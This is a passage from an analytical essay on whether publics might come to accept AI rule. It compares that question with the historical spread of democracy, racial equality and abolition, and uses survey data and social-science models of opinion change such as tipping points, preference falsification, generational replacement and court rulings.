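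#### Can more democracy make people like it less?

The political scientist Christopher Claassen found almost the opposite. He combined national surveys from 135 countries over up to 30 years to track each country's average support for democracy. Support fell when a country became more democratic and rose when it became less so. He compared this to a thermostat, which turns the heating down as a room warms up.

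*In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen, 2023) reported that a moderate increase in democracy lowered support for it at once by 6% to 7% of a standard deviation, and by 9% to 11% in total over the following years. These figures were calculated after correcting some errors in the data, and are almost the same as the earlier ones. The main cause of the drop seemed to be stronger courts, stronger checks on leaders and more protection for minorities, rather than freer elections. Some voters may like choosing a government but dislike judges who stop it from doing what they want.

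But the result depends heavily on how researchers count the answers. In some surveys, people rate democracy as very good, fairly good or bad, and researchers must decide whether "fairly good" counts as support. They must also decide how to treat "don't know" answers. Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*, repeated the analysis with 16 reasonable combinations of these choices. Support rose significantly within three decades of an increase in democracy in 11 of them, and did not fall significantly over the long run in any.

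This leaves little reason to believe in a lasting backlash, though Hu and colleagues consider the wider question unsettled. A slow rise in support is more likely, especially as two large studies of individuals also suggest one. But that rise is a poor basis for predicting that people will get used to AI rule, because it is slow, depends on success, and has so far appeared clearly only for a system in which people can vote.

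### How secure is the norm?

The second step of the argument from moral change is that democracy became widely accepted. Pollsters have found wide stated support for it almost everywhere they have asked. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* describes a 2023 survey in 24 countries. In the typical country, 77% of respondents thought representative democracy was a good way to govern, while 26% said the same of a strong leader whom parliament and the courts cannot stop, and 15% of military rule.

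Rule by experts was far more popular. In the typical country, 58% thought it would be good for experts, instead of elected officials, to decide what is best for the country, and support had grown in many places since 2017. Many people must have approved of both experts and elected representatives, because support for the two adds up to much more than 100%. This is probably the most encouraging survey result for supporters of AI rule, since an AI ruler is meant to be an expert.

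People seem less keen on experts when they consider a particular decision. Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024), in *Beyond parliamentarism*, asked 5,008 Italians in August 2021 to judge different ways of deciding on inheritance tax and soft drugs. Participants liked referendums best. They did not prefer experts to parliament for making the final decision, although they sometimes liked a process better if parliament consulted experts first. Italians have lived under several governments led by unelected experts, so they had more experience to draw on than most people. The German experiments on AI had similar results, in that people accepted advice from AI but were reluctant to give it the final say.

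Americans are more hostile to experts, at least when asked a leading question. In a December 2025 YouGov poll, 61% agreed that the people, "not experts or elites", should make most political decisions. That wording groups experts with elites, so someone who dislikes elites but trusts doctors would find it hard to answer. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports a fairer test from early 2026, in which Americans rated three imaginary governments. Democrats and Republicans both rated a strong democracy highest and an undemocratic government lowest, even though they disagreed sharply about how democratic the United States was.

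Satisfaction with democracy in practice is much less stable than support for the idea. In spring 2026, Pew Research Center found that 61% of South Koreans were satisfied with how their democracy was working, up from 28% a year earlier. Between the two surveys, they had elected a new president to replace the one parliament impeached. In the United States, satisfaction fell from 37% to 30% over the same year. A fall like this could make people curious about alternatives to democracy, but it is just as likely to mean they want a different president.

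Support for democracy has not stopped governments from dismantling it. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares governments around the world using ratings by thousands of country experts. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were becoming less democratic, up from 12 twenty years earlier, and 18 were becoming more democratic, down from 27. Over the same period, the share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from 50% to 74%.

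India accounts for most of that last change. It has about 18% of the world's population, and the experts now class it as an autocracy that holds elections, which its government rejects. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has fallen by about 10% since its peak in 2012. Our World in Data (2022), in an article updated in April 2026, describes the decline as substantial but limited. Staffan Lindberg, who edited the 2026 report, thinks the present reversal is slower and less violent than those of the twentieth century, according to Re: Russia.

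Most autocrats still hold elections. Of the 92 autocracies in the 2026 report, 57 let people vote for more than one party but tilt the contest by censoring the media or harassing opponents. Rulers would be unlikely to bother if nobody cared about elections. The democratic norm is therefore secure in what people say and what rulers pretend, but much less secure in how rulers govern. If AI rule won acceptance as democracy did, that acceptance would probably also be patchy and reversible.

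### Voting to give up power

Voters have sometimes approved the loss of their own power. France gave the vote to all adult men in 1848, which increased the electorate from about 250,000 to more than nine million. That December, voters elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, as president with about 74% of the vote. The constitution did not allow him a second consecutive term. On 2 December 1851 he used the army to dissolve parliament, and later that month he asked voters to let him stay in power and write a new constitution.

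In December 1851, about 7.4 million French men voted to keep Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte in power after his coup, and 640,000 voted against. In November 1852 he asked them to make him emperor, and 7.8 million agreed while 250,000 refused. About two million did not vote.

These votes were not free. Soldiers had shot civilians in Paris, and the authorities arrested some 27,000 people after risings in the provinces and sent thousands of them to Algeria. A third of the country was under martial law in December 1851. The government had closed hostile newspapers, and local officials handed out "yes" ballots, but "no" ballots were hard to find. A villager who voted no could reasonably worry that the mayor would find out.

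Voters also had reasons other than fear to support Bonaparte. He had won easily in 1848, when opponents could campaign against him. In 1851 he also posed as a friend of universal suffrage by giving back the vote that parliament had taken from about three million poorer men the year before. Many peasants probably preferred him to the politicians in Paris. With so much intimidation, nobody can say whether he would have won a fair vote, or by how much.

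The plebiscites are evidence that people will sometimes hand power to a ruler they cannot easily remove. They are weaker evidence that people would accept a machine, since French voters chose a man with a famous name who claimed to act for them. The huge majorities also did not protect him for long. In May 1870 more than seven million men again voted yes, this time to approve his reforms to the empire. In September the Prussian army captured him at Sedan. Within two days a crowd in Paris had demanded a republic and the empire had fallen, with hardly anyone willing to defend it.

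## How did racial equality become widely accepted?

Pollsters have asked Americans about race since the 1940s. In September 1958 the polling company Gallup asked whether people approved of marriage between "white and colored people", and 4% did while 94% did not. By 2021, 94% approved, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). The evidence that most people once rejected a norm and later accepted it is therefore much stronger for racial equality than for democracy, at least in the United States, where the polls go back furthest.

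It is mainly a claim about white Americans, though. Gallup has no separate figure for Black respondents in 1958, but ten years later 56% of them approved, compared with 17% of white respondents. The sociologist Lawrence Bobo (2001) points out in *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century* that Black Americans have overwhelmingly favoured integrated schools and neighbourhoods for as long as there have been figures. As with the vote, most of the people the old rules excluded did not need persuading.

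### Sixty years of answers about marriage

The table shows the share of each group that approved of marriage between Black and white people. The figures up to 2007 come from *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007).

| Year | All adults | White adults | Black adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 4% | no figure |
| 1968 | 20% | 17% | 56% |
| 1978 | 36% | 33% | 66% |
| 1983 | 43% | 38% | 71% |
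| 1991 | 48% | 44% | 70% |
| 1994 | 48% | 45% | 68% |
| 1997 | 64% | 61% | 77% |
| 2007 | 77% | 75% | 85% |
| 2021 | 94% | 93% | 96% (all non-white adults) |

The law changed long before most of these answers did. Richard Loving, who was white, and Mildred Jeter, who was not, married in Washington, D.C., a few months before Gallup's first poll. Their home state of Virginia convicted them of a crime for marrying. In June 1967, in *Loving v. Virginia*, the Supreme Court ruled that laws against interracial marriage were unconstitutional. Gallup first found a majority in favour of these marriages in 1997, three decades later.

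The exact date of that majority is uncertain. Approval hardly moved for three years, then rose by 16 points between September 1994 and early 1997, while the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%. Differences between the two surveys may explain some of this jump.

The court was also closer to public opinion than the table suggests. In January 1965 Gallup found that 48% of Americans approved of laws that made these marriages a crime, while 46% disapproved. Among white Southerners, 72% approved. Many Americans evidently disapproved of the marriages but did not want to prosecute the couples. People can tolerate something they dislike more easily when it requires nothing of them, and a neighbour's marriage requires much less of them than a government does.

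In 1968, 72% of Americans disapproved of marriage between white and non-white people, compared with 21% of Swedes and 25% of French people. Americans had much further to move than people in most of the 13 countries polled, so the speed of their change is a poor guide to what happens elsewhere. Much of the shift came from people changing their minds, since Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* found that every generation's approval rose by at least 30 points between 1991 and 2011.

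### Which presidents would people accept?

Another Gallup series is closer to the question of AI rule because it concerns who may govern. In 1937 Gallup began asking Americans whether they would vote for a well-qualified presidential candidate from their own party who was Catholic, Jewish or a woman, and it later added other groups. The table combines a 1999 Gallup report with an update, Gallup (2020).

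| Candidate | First reading | 1978 | 1999 | 2020 | Average gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 37% (1958) | 77% | 95% | 96% | about 10 points |
| Woman | 33% (1937) | 76% | 92% | 93% | about 7 points |
| Jewish | 46% (1937) | 82% | 92% | 93% | about 6 points |
| Gay or lesbian | 26% (1978) | 26% | 59% | 78% | about 12 points |
| Atheist | 18% (1958) | 40% | 49% | 60% | about 7 points |

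Willingness rose in every category, but with long pauses that the averages don't show. Willingness to vote for a woman was 33% in both 1937 and 1945, then reached 48% in 1949. Willingness to vote for a Black candidate doubled in twenty years, then stayed at 77% from 1978 to 1984. In 1958 Americans were much more willing to elect a woman than a Black man, but by 1978 they were equally willing. Extrapolating any of these trends twenty years ahead would often have produced badly wrong predictions.

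Some groups hardly gained any support. In 1967, 75% of Americans said they would vote for a Mormon, and in 1999, 79% said so. Only 45% said in 2020 that they would vote for a socialist, slightly fewer than in 2015. People who argue that the public gets used to new kinds of ruler naturally think first of Black candidates rather than Mormons or socialists.

The question is also easy to say yes to. It describes the candidate as well qualified and from the respondent's own party, and treats their race or religion as incidental. A fair equivalent for AI would ask people to suppose that their own party had nominated a well-qualified machine. Even then the comparison would be loose, because a Black president still faces elections, Congress and the courts, whereas the strongest kind of AI rule would also remove those limits.

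#### From polls to elections

Americans did not elect a Black or female president soon after most said they would vote for one. By 1965, according to Gallup, a lasting majority said they would vote for a Black president, but Barack Obama did not win until 2008. Most Americans have said since 1955 that they would vote for a woman. No woman has become president, although Hillary Clinton won the most votes in 2016.

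By contrast, Americans' willingness to vote for a Catholic rose after one was elected president. In May 1960, 71% were willing and 21% were not. John F. Kennedy won that November, and by August 1961 willingness had risen to 82%. A candidate can win while a large minority objects to electing anyone from their group, and some of the objectors may change their minds after seeing the result.

Experiments suggest that most voters now care little about a candidate's race or sex. Coppock, Blyth and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 243 studies from 52 countries in *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?* The studies asked 434,079 people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly varied characteristics. Party and policy mattered much more than race, gender, age or religion. It is also easier to act on a prejudice without revealing it in such a choice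 than when answering a direct question, because respondents can say they preferred the other candidate's policies. The small effects of race are therefore more convincing than Gallup's 96%, although nobody in these studies was choosing a real president.

Acceptance of other groups is less secure. Metro Weekly's *Voters Penalize Gay and Trans Candidates in Politico Poll* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment for *Politico* in which voters did not significantly penalise candidates for their race or gender, but did penalise those described as gay or transgender. Saying that a male candidate had a husband seemed to hurt him less than using the word "gay". Gallup's *Felonies, Old Age Heavily Count Against Candidates* reported that between 2020 and January 2024, the share of respondents willing to vote for a Jewish candidate fell from 93% to 88%, and the share willing to vote for a gay or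 lesbian candidate fell from 78% to no more than 74%.

Some Americans also doubt that other voters would elect a woman or a Jewish candidate as president. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more skeptical that a woman will be president* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 37% of Americans thought it unlikely that they would live to see a woman elected president, up from 26% three years earlier. Such doubts may be too pessimistic. In *Who is the most electable?*, the political scientist Seth Masket (2026) describes Jewish relatives who opposed nominating a Jewish candidate because they were sure the country would not vote for one. A few weeks earlier, Jewish politicians had won re-election in Georgia by 18 points and in Pennsylvania by 22. Both were incumbents in a very good year for their party, so the results prove little about a presidential election, but they don't suggest that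 voters broadly refuse to support Jewish candidates.

### Equality in principle and in practice

In the early 1940s, 68% of white Americans said Black and white children should go to separate schools, and 54% said white people should have the first chance at jobs. By 1995, according to Bobo, 96% of white Americans said Black and white children should go to the same schools. In the early 1970s, pollsters had stopped asking the question about jobs because almost everyone gave the same answer.

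White Americans were much less keen on measures to bring equality about. Howard Schuman, Charlotte Steeh, Bobo and Maria Krysan tracked support for both the principle and the measures in *Racial Attitudes in America* (1997), the standard work on these polls. For example, pollsters asked whether Black and white children should go to the same schools, and whether the federal government should "see to it" that they did. White support for federal action was always far lower, a difference researchers call the principle-implementation gap.

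White support for the principle of racial equality has long exceeded white support for policies to advance it. Krysan and Moberg (2016), in *A Portrait of African American and White Racial Attitudes*, report that white support for spending on programmes to help Black people, and for preferential treatment in jobs, peaked in the 1960s and 1970s and has been low and roughly flat since the 1980s. Over the same decades, support for the principle became almost unanimous.

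Researchers disagree about the reason. David Sears and his colleagues concluded from four surveys that racism still drove much of the opposition to these policies. Paul Sniderman and Edward Carmines, who built experiments into their surveys, concluded that prejudice was not a main reason for opposing affirmative action. The evidence that Bobo collects partly supports both views. Most white people supported extra training for minorities, and both Black and white people rejected quotas, so some of the opposition was to the method. But white parents were also less willing to send their children to a school if more of its pupils were Black, which views about the proper role of the federal government can't explain.

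Attitudes to AI in government seem to show the opposite pattern, with more support for particular uses than for the principle that a machine may make the rules. If this continued, AI systems could take over much of the work of government while most people still told pollsters that machines should not govern.

### What stated approval hides

Some people who approve of racial equality in a survey are probably hiding their real opinion because of social pressure. Krysan and Moberg warn that this behaviour, known as preference falsification, may account for part of the improvement in white respondents' answers about Black neighbours and interracial marriage.

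Researchers have used list experiments to measure prejudice that people may not admit to. In a 1991 survey, interviewers read some participants a list of three things that might make people angry, such as a higher petrol tax, and asked how many of the items made them angry, but not which ones. Other participants, chosen at random, heard the same list plus a fourth item, a Black family moving in next door. Prejudiced people could therefore answer honestly without revealing that this item angered them. The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of people it angered.

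In *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"* (1997), James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens used this method to estimate that 42% of white Southerners were angry at the idea of a Black family next door. At that time, hardly any white Americans told pollsters they would move away if it happened. The difference is large enough to matter, even though being angry is not the same as moving and list experiments give rough estimates.

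Matthew Streb and colleagues used the same method in *Social Desirability Effects and Support for a Female American President* (2008) and estimated that about 26% of Americans were angry or upset at the idea of a female president. In 2007, 88% told Gallup they would vote for a woman from their own party. Both figures could be accurate, because a voter who is upset by the idea might still prefer a woman from their own party to a candidate from the other.

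Elections provide another check, because people vote in secret. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several Black candidates did worse than the final polls predicted. Daniel Hopkins's *No More Wilder Effect, Never a Whitman Effect* (2009) compared polls with results in Senate and governor's races from 1989 to 2006. Black candidates fell short of their polls by a few points until the mid-1990s, and then the gap disappeared. Female candidates had no such gap. So social pressure distorted the polls for a time, but by far too little to explain a rise of nearly 60 points.

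Krysan and Moberg add that pressure to give a tolerant answer is itself a change. A white Southerner in 1958 felt no need to hide his objection to interracial marriage. If his grandson also objects but keeps quiet, the social norm has changed even though the family's private opinion has not.

Negative stereotypes lasted longer than open support for segregation. In a 1990 survey described by Bobo, 54% of white respondents rated Black people as less intelligent than white people, though fewer than in the past thought the difference was inborn. People can also approve of interracial marriage without changing much in their own lives. Fewer than 1% of American marriages were between a Black and a white person when a majority already approved of such marriages, according to an older Gallup report.

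#### Recent movement

Some attitudes to race have moved back in the past few years. PBS's *Americans’ views on racial discrimination have shifted substantially in 4 years* reports that the share of adults who think Black people face high levels of discrimination has fallen since spring 2021, when it was 60%. In a June 2026 CNN poll, just under half of Americans thought society had gone too far in accepting different cultures, gender identities, sexual orientations and backgrounds, up six points from a year before (Edwards-Levy, Svitek and Doran, 2026, *Americans are divided on ‘culture war’ issues, a new CNN poll finds*). The question covered all these groups together, so the result doesn't show how much of the rise is about race.

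The parties have also moved apart on race. Voter Study Group's *Racing Apart* (2021) found that most of the divergence between 2011 and 2020 came from Democrats becoming much more liberal. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* suggests that opinion may now move against whichever party holds the White House, similar to the thermostatic pattern in Claassen's work on democracy. If so, some of the recent shift could reverse under another president.

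These recent polls show changing opinions about how much discrimination remains and how far society should go to address it. People can disagree about both while agreeing on equality in principle. None of the polls asked whether Black and white people should be allowed to marry each other or attend the same schools.

### The campaign against school desegregation

In May 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. A little over half of Americans told pollsters that they approved. Most white Southerners did not approve, and their politicians organised a campaign that Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia called massive resistance. In 1956, 101 Southern members of Congress signed a manifesto promising to use "all lawful means" to reverse the decision.

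Southern states found many ways to avoid integrating their schools. They let officials assign pupils to schools using criteria that did not mention race but kept the races apart. They paid for white children to go to private schools, and some closed any public school that a court had ordered to integrate. When Black parents petitioned for integration, members of the Citizens' Councils, who were often local businessmen, sacked them or refused them credit.

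In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black pupils out of Central High School in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort them in. The next year the governor closed the city's high schools, and residents voted 19,470 to 7,561 to keep them closed rather than integrate them. Thousands of teenagers had to go to school elsewhere. In May 1959, after segregationists on the school board tried to dismiss 44 teachers and other staff, voters removed those board members. The high schools reopened in August with a handful of Black pupils in formerly white classrooms. Few voters had probably come to support integration in the eight months between the two votes, but they had seen that resisting it closed schools and threatened teachers' jobs.

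Prince Edward County in Virginia resisted desegregation for longer. It closed all its public schools from 1959 to 1964. White children went to a new private academy, and many Black children got no formal schooling.

For a decade, the resistance kept Southern schools almost entirely segregated. In the 1963–64 school year, only 1.2% of Black pupils in the former Confederate states went to school with any white pupils, according to Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991). By 1972–73 the figure was 91%. Rosenberg gives most of the credit to Congress and the president. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let federal officials cut off money to segregated school districts, and an education act the following year greatly increased the amount those districts could lose. The courts also became stricter in 1968, when the Supreme Court demanded desegregation plans that would work at once.

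Opponents of integration then turned from open defiance to quieter ways of avoiding it. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not usually make suburbs help to integrate a city's schools, so white families could avoid a desegregation order by moving to the suburbs. Others paid for private schools. The share of Black pupils in the South who attended mostly white schools peaked at about 44% in 1988 and had fallen to 23% by 2011, according to Gary Orfield and Erica Frankenberg's *Brown at 60* (2014). It fell partly because white children had become a smaller share of all pupils.

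Experiencing school desegregation did not reliably make white people more accepting of racial equality. *The Impact of School Desegregation on Attitudes and Politics* compares white adults whose schools were desegregated in their childhood with others from the same counties who missed it. Those who experienced desegregation were more conservative and had more negative attitudes to Black people. *The Long-Run Effects of School Racial Diversity on Political Identity* (2021), by Stephen Billings, Eric Chyn and Kareem Haggag, studies Charlotte, North Carolina, after it ended race-based busing in 2002. White pupils there who were assigned to schools with more minority pupils were less likely to register as Republicans when they grew up. The two findings may both be right, because party registration is only a rough sign of racial attitudes and Charlotte's pupils had not lived through the bitter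 early years of desegregation.

Desegregation is the best test in American history of whether organised public refusal can stop a change. Refusal delayed desegregation by ten years and limited it afterwards, but failed to stop it because the federal government had more money and soldiers than the Southern states, and more support in the rest of the country. An AI government that most of the country opposed could not count on such support, so it would need to have the money and soldiers already.

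### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Racial equality could not become a norm while slavery was legal, but abolition was a separate change. Many white people who wanted to end slavery did not think Black people were their equals.

Until the late 1780s, most Britons who thought about the slave trade assumed it could not be changed, according to the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023). A small group in London then began campaigning against it, and within a few years people across the country were signing petitions and boycotting sugar. Enslaved people fought for their own freedom, most successfully in the revolution that began in Haiti in 1791. Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in its colonies. The United States ended slavery in 1865, after a civil war.

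Historians have long argued over whether slavery would have ended without the campaigners. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Seymour Drescher disputed the claim about profits in *Econocide* (1977), showing that the slave economy was still valuable and growing when Parliament abolished the slave trade. He gave much of the credit to mass campaigning by ordinary Britons. Wyman-McCarthy regards the claim about declining profits as disproved, but says the claim about free-market ideas has held up better.

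Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British antislavery movement began when it did because of the American Revolution, which made slavery a political issue and led Britons to question the purpose of their empire. Evangelicals and Quakers then found that opposing slavery also helped their other causes. Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "actually very unlikely", although he accepts that nobody can prove or disprove this. His main evidence is that slavery was still making people rich. He knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that decided to stop.

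The philosopher William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He uses abolition to argue that moral progress is not automatic, and that a few committed people can change the values of later generations while those values are still unsettled. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses what the campaigners chose to do with it.

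Almost every country has since abolished slavery, but this does not show that abolition was likely, because the countries did not decide independently. The British navy spent decades suppressing other nations' slave trades, so one unlikely success may have caused many of the rest. Forced labour similar to slavery also returned to Europe after the continent had supposedly abandoned it. Drescher's *Abolition* (2009) includes the forced labour of millions under Stalin and Hitler. Industrialisation might still have ended slavery eventually, but those regimes found many uses for forced workers in an industrial economy.

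If Brown is right, abolition gives very little support to the strong form of the argument from moral change, because an event that might easily not have happened is poor evidence of a general tendency. He also thinks that ideals alone would not have ended slavery, and that abolition had to seem useful to important people. Supporters of AI rule may find it easier to persuade such people that it is useful than to win over the public.

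## What makes majorities change their minds about a norm?

Campaigns, wars, new laws and new generations overlapped in the histories of democracy and racial equality, so it is hard to tell which of them changed people's minds. Social scientists have tried to study some of these processes separately, and four matter most for AI rule: hidden opinions coming into the open, young people replacing old ones, new laws making a change seem settled, and people getting used to something by living with it.

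### Thresholds and hidden opinion

Many people will join something risky or embarrassing only after enough others have joined. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must join before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

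Suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. Someone still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a reporter would probably describe one as a mob and the other as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker.

Granovetter wrote the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people rioting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, ten rioters are enough to meet the thresholds of eleven people, so the riot grows. In the altered crowd, one rioter is enough to meet the threshold of only one person, who is already rioting, so the riot stops.

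We therefore can't safely infer what people want from what a crowd does. A country where hardly anyone campaigns for AI rule could, in principle, contain many people who would join a campaign if a few more of their neighbours did.

Granovetter's example exaggerates how fragile these chains are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated similar crowds but let people occasionally join before their threshold was reached or hold back after it was. With a little of this randomness, small gaps in the thresholds mostly stopped mattering, because someone soon joined early. The result then depended more on how much people wanted to riot. If the same is true of politics, a chance event will do little for a cause that few people care about.

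#### Private views and public ones

Governments can also misjudge opinion because people lie about it. The economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) models people as choosing which side to support in public based on how others will treat them and how uncomfortable it is to pretend. How others treat them depends on how many people are on each side, and the discomfort grows with the gap between their public and private positions. Someone who hates the government may therefore praise it while the opposition looks weak. If the opposition grows a little, those who hate the government most stop pretending, which makes it safer for people who dislike it less to do the same.

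Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and 16 months later he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted it would succeed. In December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

Kuran argues that after a revolution, people discover so many grievances that it looks inevitable. The same hindsight could distort the argument from moral change, since the spread of democracy may seem more inevitable now than anyone living through it had reason to think.

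#### How large must a minority be?

Whether a small group can win over a majority is hard to study outside a laboratory, because researchers can't choose the group's size. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an online game. The researchers recruited 194 people and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in people who kept typing a different name, whatever the other players did.

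When these committed people made up less than 25% of a group, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. When they made up 25% or more, most of the others switched every time. In one case, adding a single committed person was enough to turn failure into success.

Centola and colleagues did not expect the 25% figure to be universal. Their experiment had only ten groups, and the players had no reason to care which name won because they were only trying to match each other. A person who thinks humans should make the laws doesn't hold that view to match her neighbours, and nobody pays her to change it. The researchers' simulations suggested that some attachment to the old convention would only slightly increase the size of the minority needed to change it, but they did not test this on people with real convictions.

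The committed minority also never wavered. The 41% of young American voters who told a pollster they supported the Heartland proposal for AI rule haven't shown that level of commitment.

#### Is there hidden support for AI rule?

Some people seem to misjudge others' favourable attitudes to AI or hide their own. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey and three laboratory experiments, each with between 247 and 309 people. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less inclined to adopt it. In *Underreporting of AI use*, 338 university students reported using AI much less than they said their peers did. KQED puts the gap at 30 percentage points and notes that the students may have understated their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both.

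Part of such a gap can arise because people tend to guess too close to the middle, so they underestimate common views and overestimate rare ones. Tiede and colleagues found this pattern in a 2026 study of climate opinion, according to Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*.

A large hidden majority for AI rule is very unlikely. Feeling ashamed of using a chatbot for an essay is very different from secretly wanting one to govern. People who fill in anonymous online surveys have little reason to hide support for AI rule, yet hardly any Global Dialogues participants wanted an AI system to decide for their community. Voters in Cheyenne could support VIC by secret ballot, and very few did.

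Preference falsification might matter more after an AI system took power, if criticising it became dangerous. Public acceptance could then look strong but collapse as fast as support for the Shah did. This would fit the version of the refusal objection in which AI rule might begin but would not last.

### Generations

Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. The total change in support is roughly the sum of two parts:

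- **Cohort replacement:** the share of adults who are replaced, multiplied by the difference in support between the newcomers and those who died.
- **Individual change:** the share of adults who remain, multiplied by the change in their support.

Suppose a country has 100 adults, 30 of whom support a new norm. Over about fifteen years, 20 of them die and 20 young people reach adulthood. Only 2 of those who died supported the norm, compared with 14 of the newcomers, so replacement adds 12 supporters. Among the 80 who remain, changes of mind raise the number of supporters from 28 to 40. Total support therefore rises from 30% to 54%. If nobody had changed their mind, it would have reached only 42%, even though support was 60 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among those who died.

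The age gap over AI is smaller. In the 2024 European survey, it was about 26 points on trusting an AI app to vote. If everyone kept their present view, replacing a fifth of adults in this way would raise support by about five points. If every later generation held the same views as today's youngest adults, support would eventually level off at about 35%. A majority would require each new generation to be keener on AI than the last, or many adults to change their minds.

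#### How often do adults change their minds?

Lasting change in people's views seems to be rare over a few years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times over four years. If people revise their views, those who change their answer between the first two interviews should usually repeat the new answer in the third. If their views are settled and their answers only fluctuate, the third answer should be no closer to the second than to the first.

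For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether abortion should be legal after rape. Between the first two interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all these changes were random, about half of those people, or 129, would have given their new answer again at the last interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of lasting change.

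Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of them, and they did not find it in more than 5% of people on any question. Gay rights stood out because all six questions on the subject showed some lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that the prominence of gay rights in politics made people more willing than usual to reconsider. AI could become just as prominent, but that would not guarantee a move towards accepting AI rule.

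These results are hard to reconcile with American opinion on interracial marriage, which changed a great deal within every generation. One reason is that the method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount. Four years may also be too short to capture such a change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six surveys that followed people for longer, and it allows more room for adults to change, particularly after major life events. Adults can clearly change their minds in large numbers, but on most issues they usually don't.

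#### A young generation, or just young people?

Young people's openness to AI authority could be a generational effect, which would last as they aged, or an age effect, which would fade. People who grew up asking chatbots for advice may always find machine authority more natural than their grandparents did. But young people have also had less time to become attached to existing institutions, and they may become more cautious once they have a house, children and a pension to lose.

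To tell the two apart, pollsters would have to ask the same question for decades and see whether people who were 20 in 2026 gave the same answers at 50. The existing polls are too recent for that.

Young people's opinions are also less likely to last. Kiley and Vaisey found that on most questions where age made a clear difference, people under about 30 made more lasting changes than older people. For instance, they found no lasting change after 30 in whether people thought most others could be trusted. A 20-year-old who would let an AI system vote for her may therefore still change her mind. Older people may not have settled views of AI either, because it is so new. The age gap is weak evidence of a future majority. Even if the gap were entirely generational, that majority would be slow to arrive, because younger generations replace older ones slowly.

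### Law and inevitability

A court ruling can change what people think others believe without changing what they believe themselves. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times before and after the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples had a right to marry. After the ruling, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change.

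The size of the shift is unclear. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of Paluck's research group, describes it as twice the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. Personal support had risen by about 20 points in that time, so the shift would have been about 40 points almost overnight, which is hard to believe as it stands.

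Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. Some participants read a fake expert opinion that a ruling for same-sex marriage was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. People who thought it likely became more favourable to same-sex marriage themselves and also thought that others were more favourable. The survey around the real ruling is better evidence of what happens outside a laboratory, but it ended only four weeks afterwards, which may be too soon for personal views to change.

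Over a longer period, attitudes do seem to follow the law. According to the McGill Reporter, anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage as it had before. But in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. People there may have resented outsiders making the decision, or they may have been less ready for it. Either reason would be a problem for a government that installed an AI ruler without much local support.

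#### When the law goes against the majority

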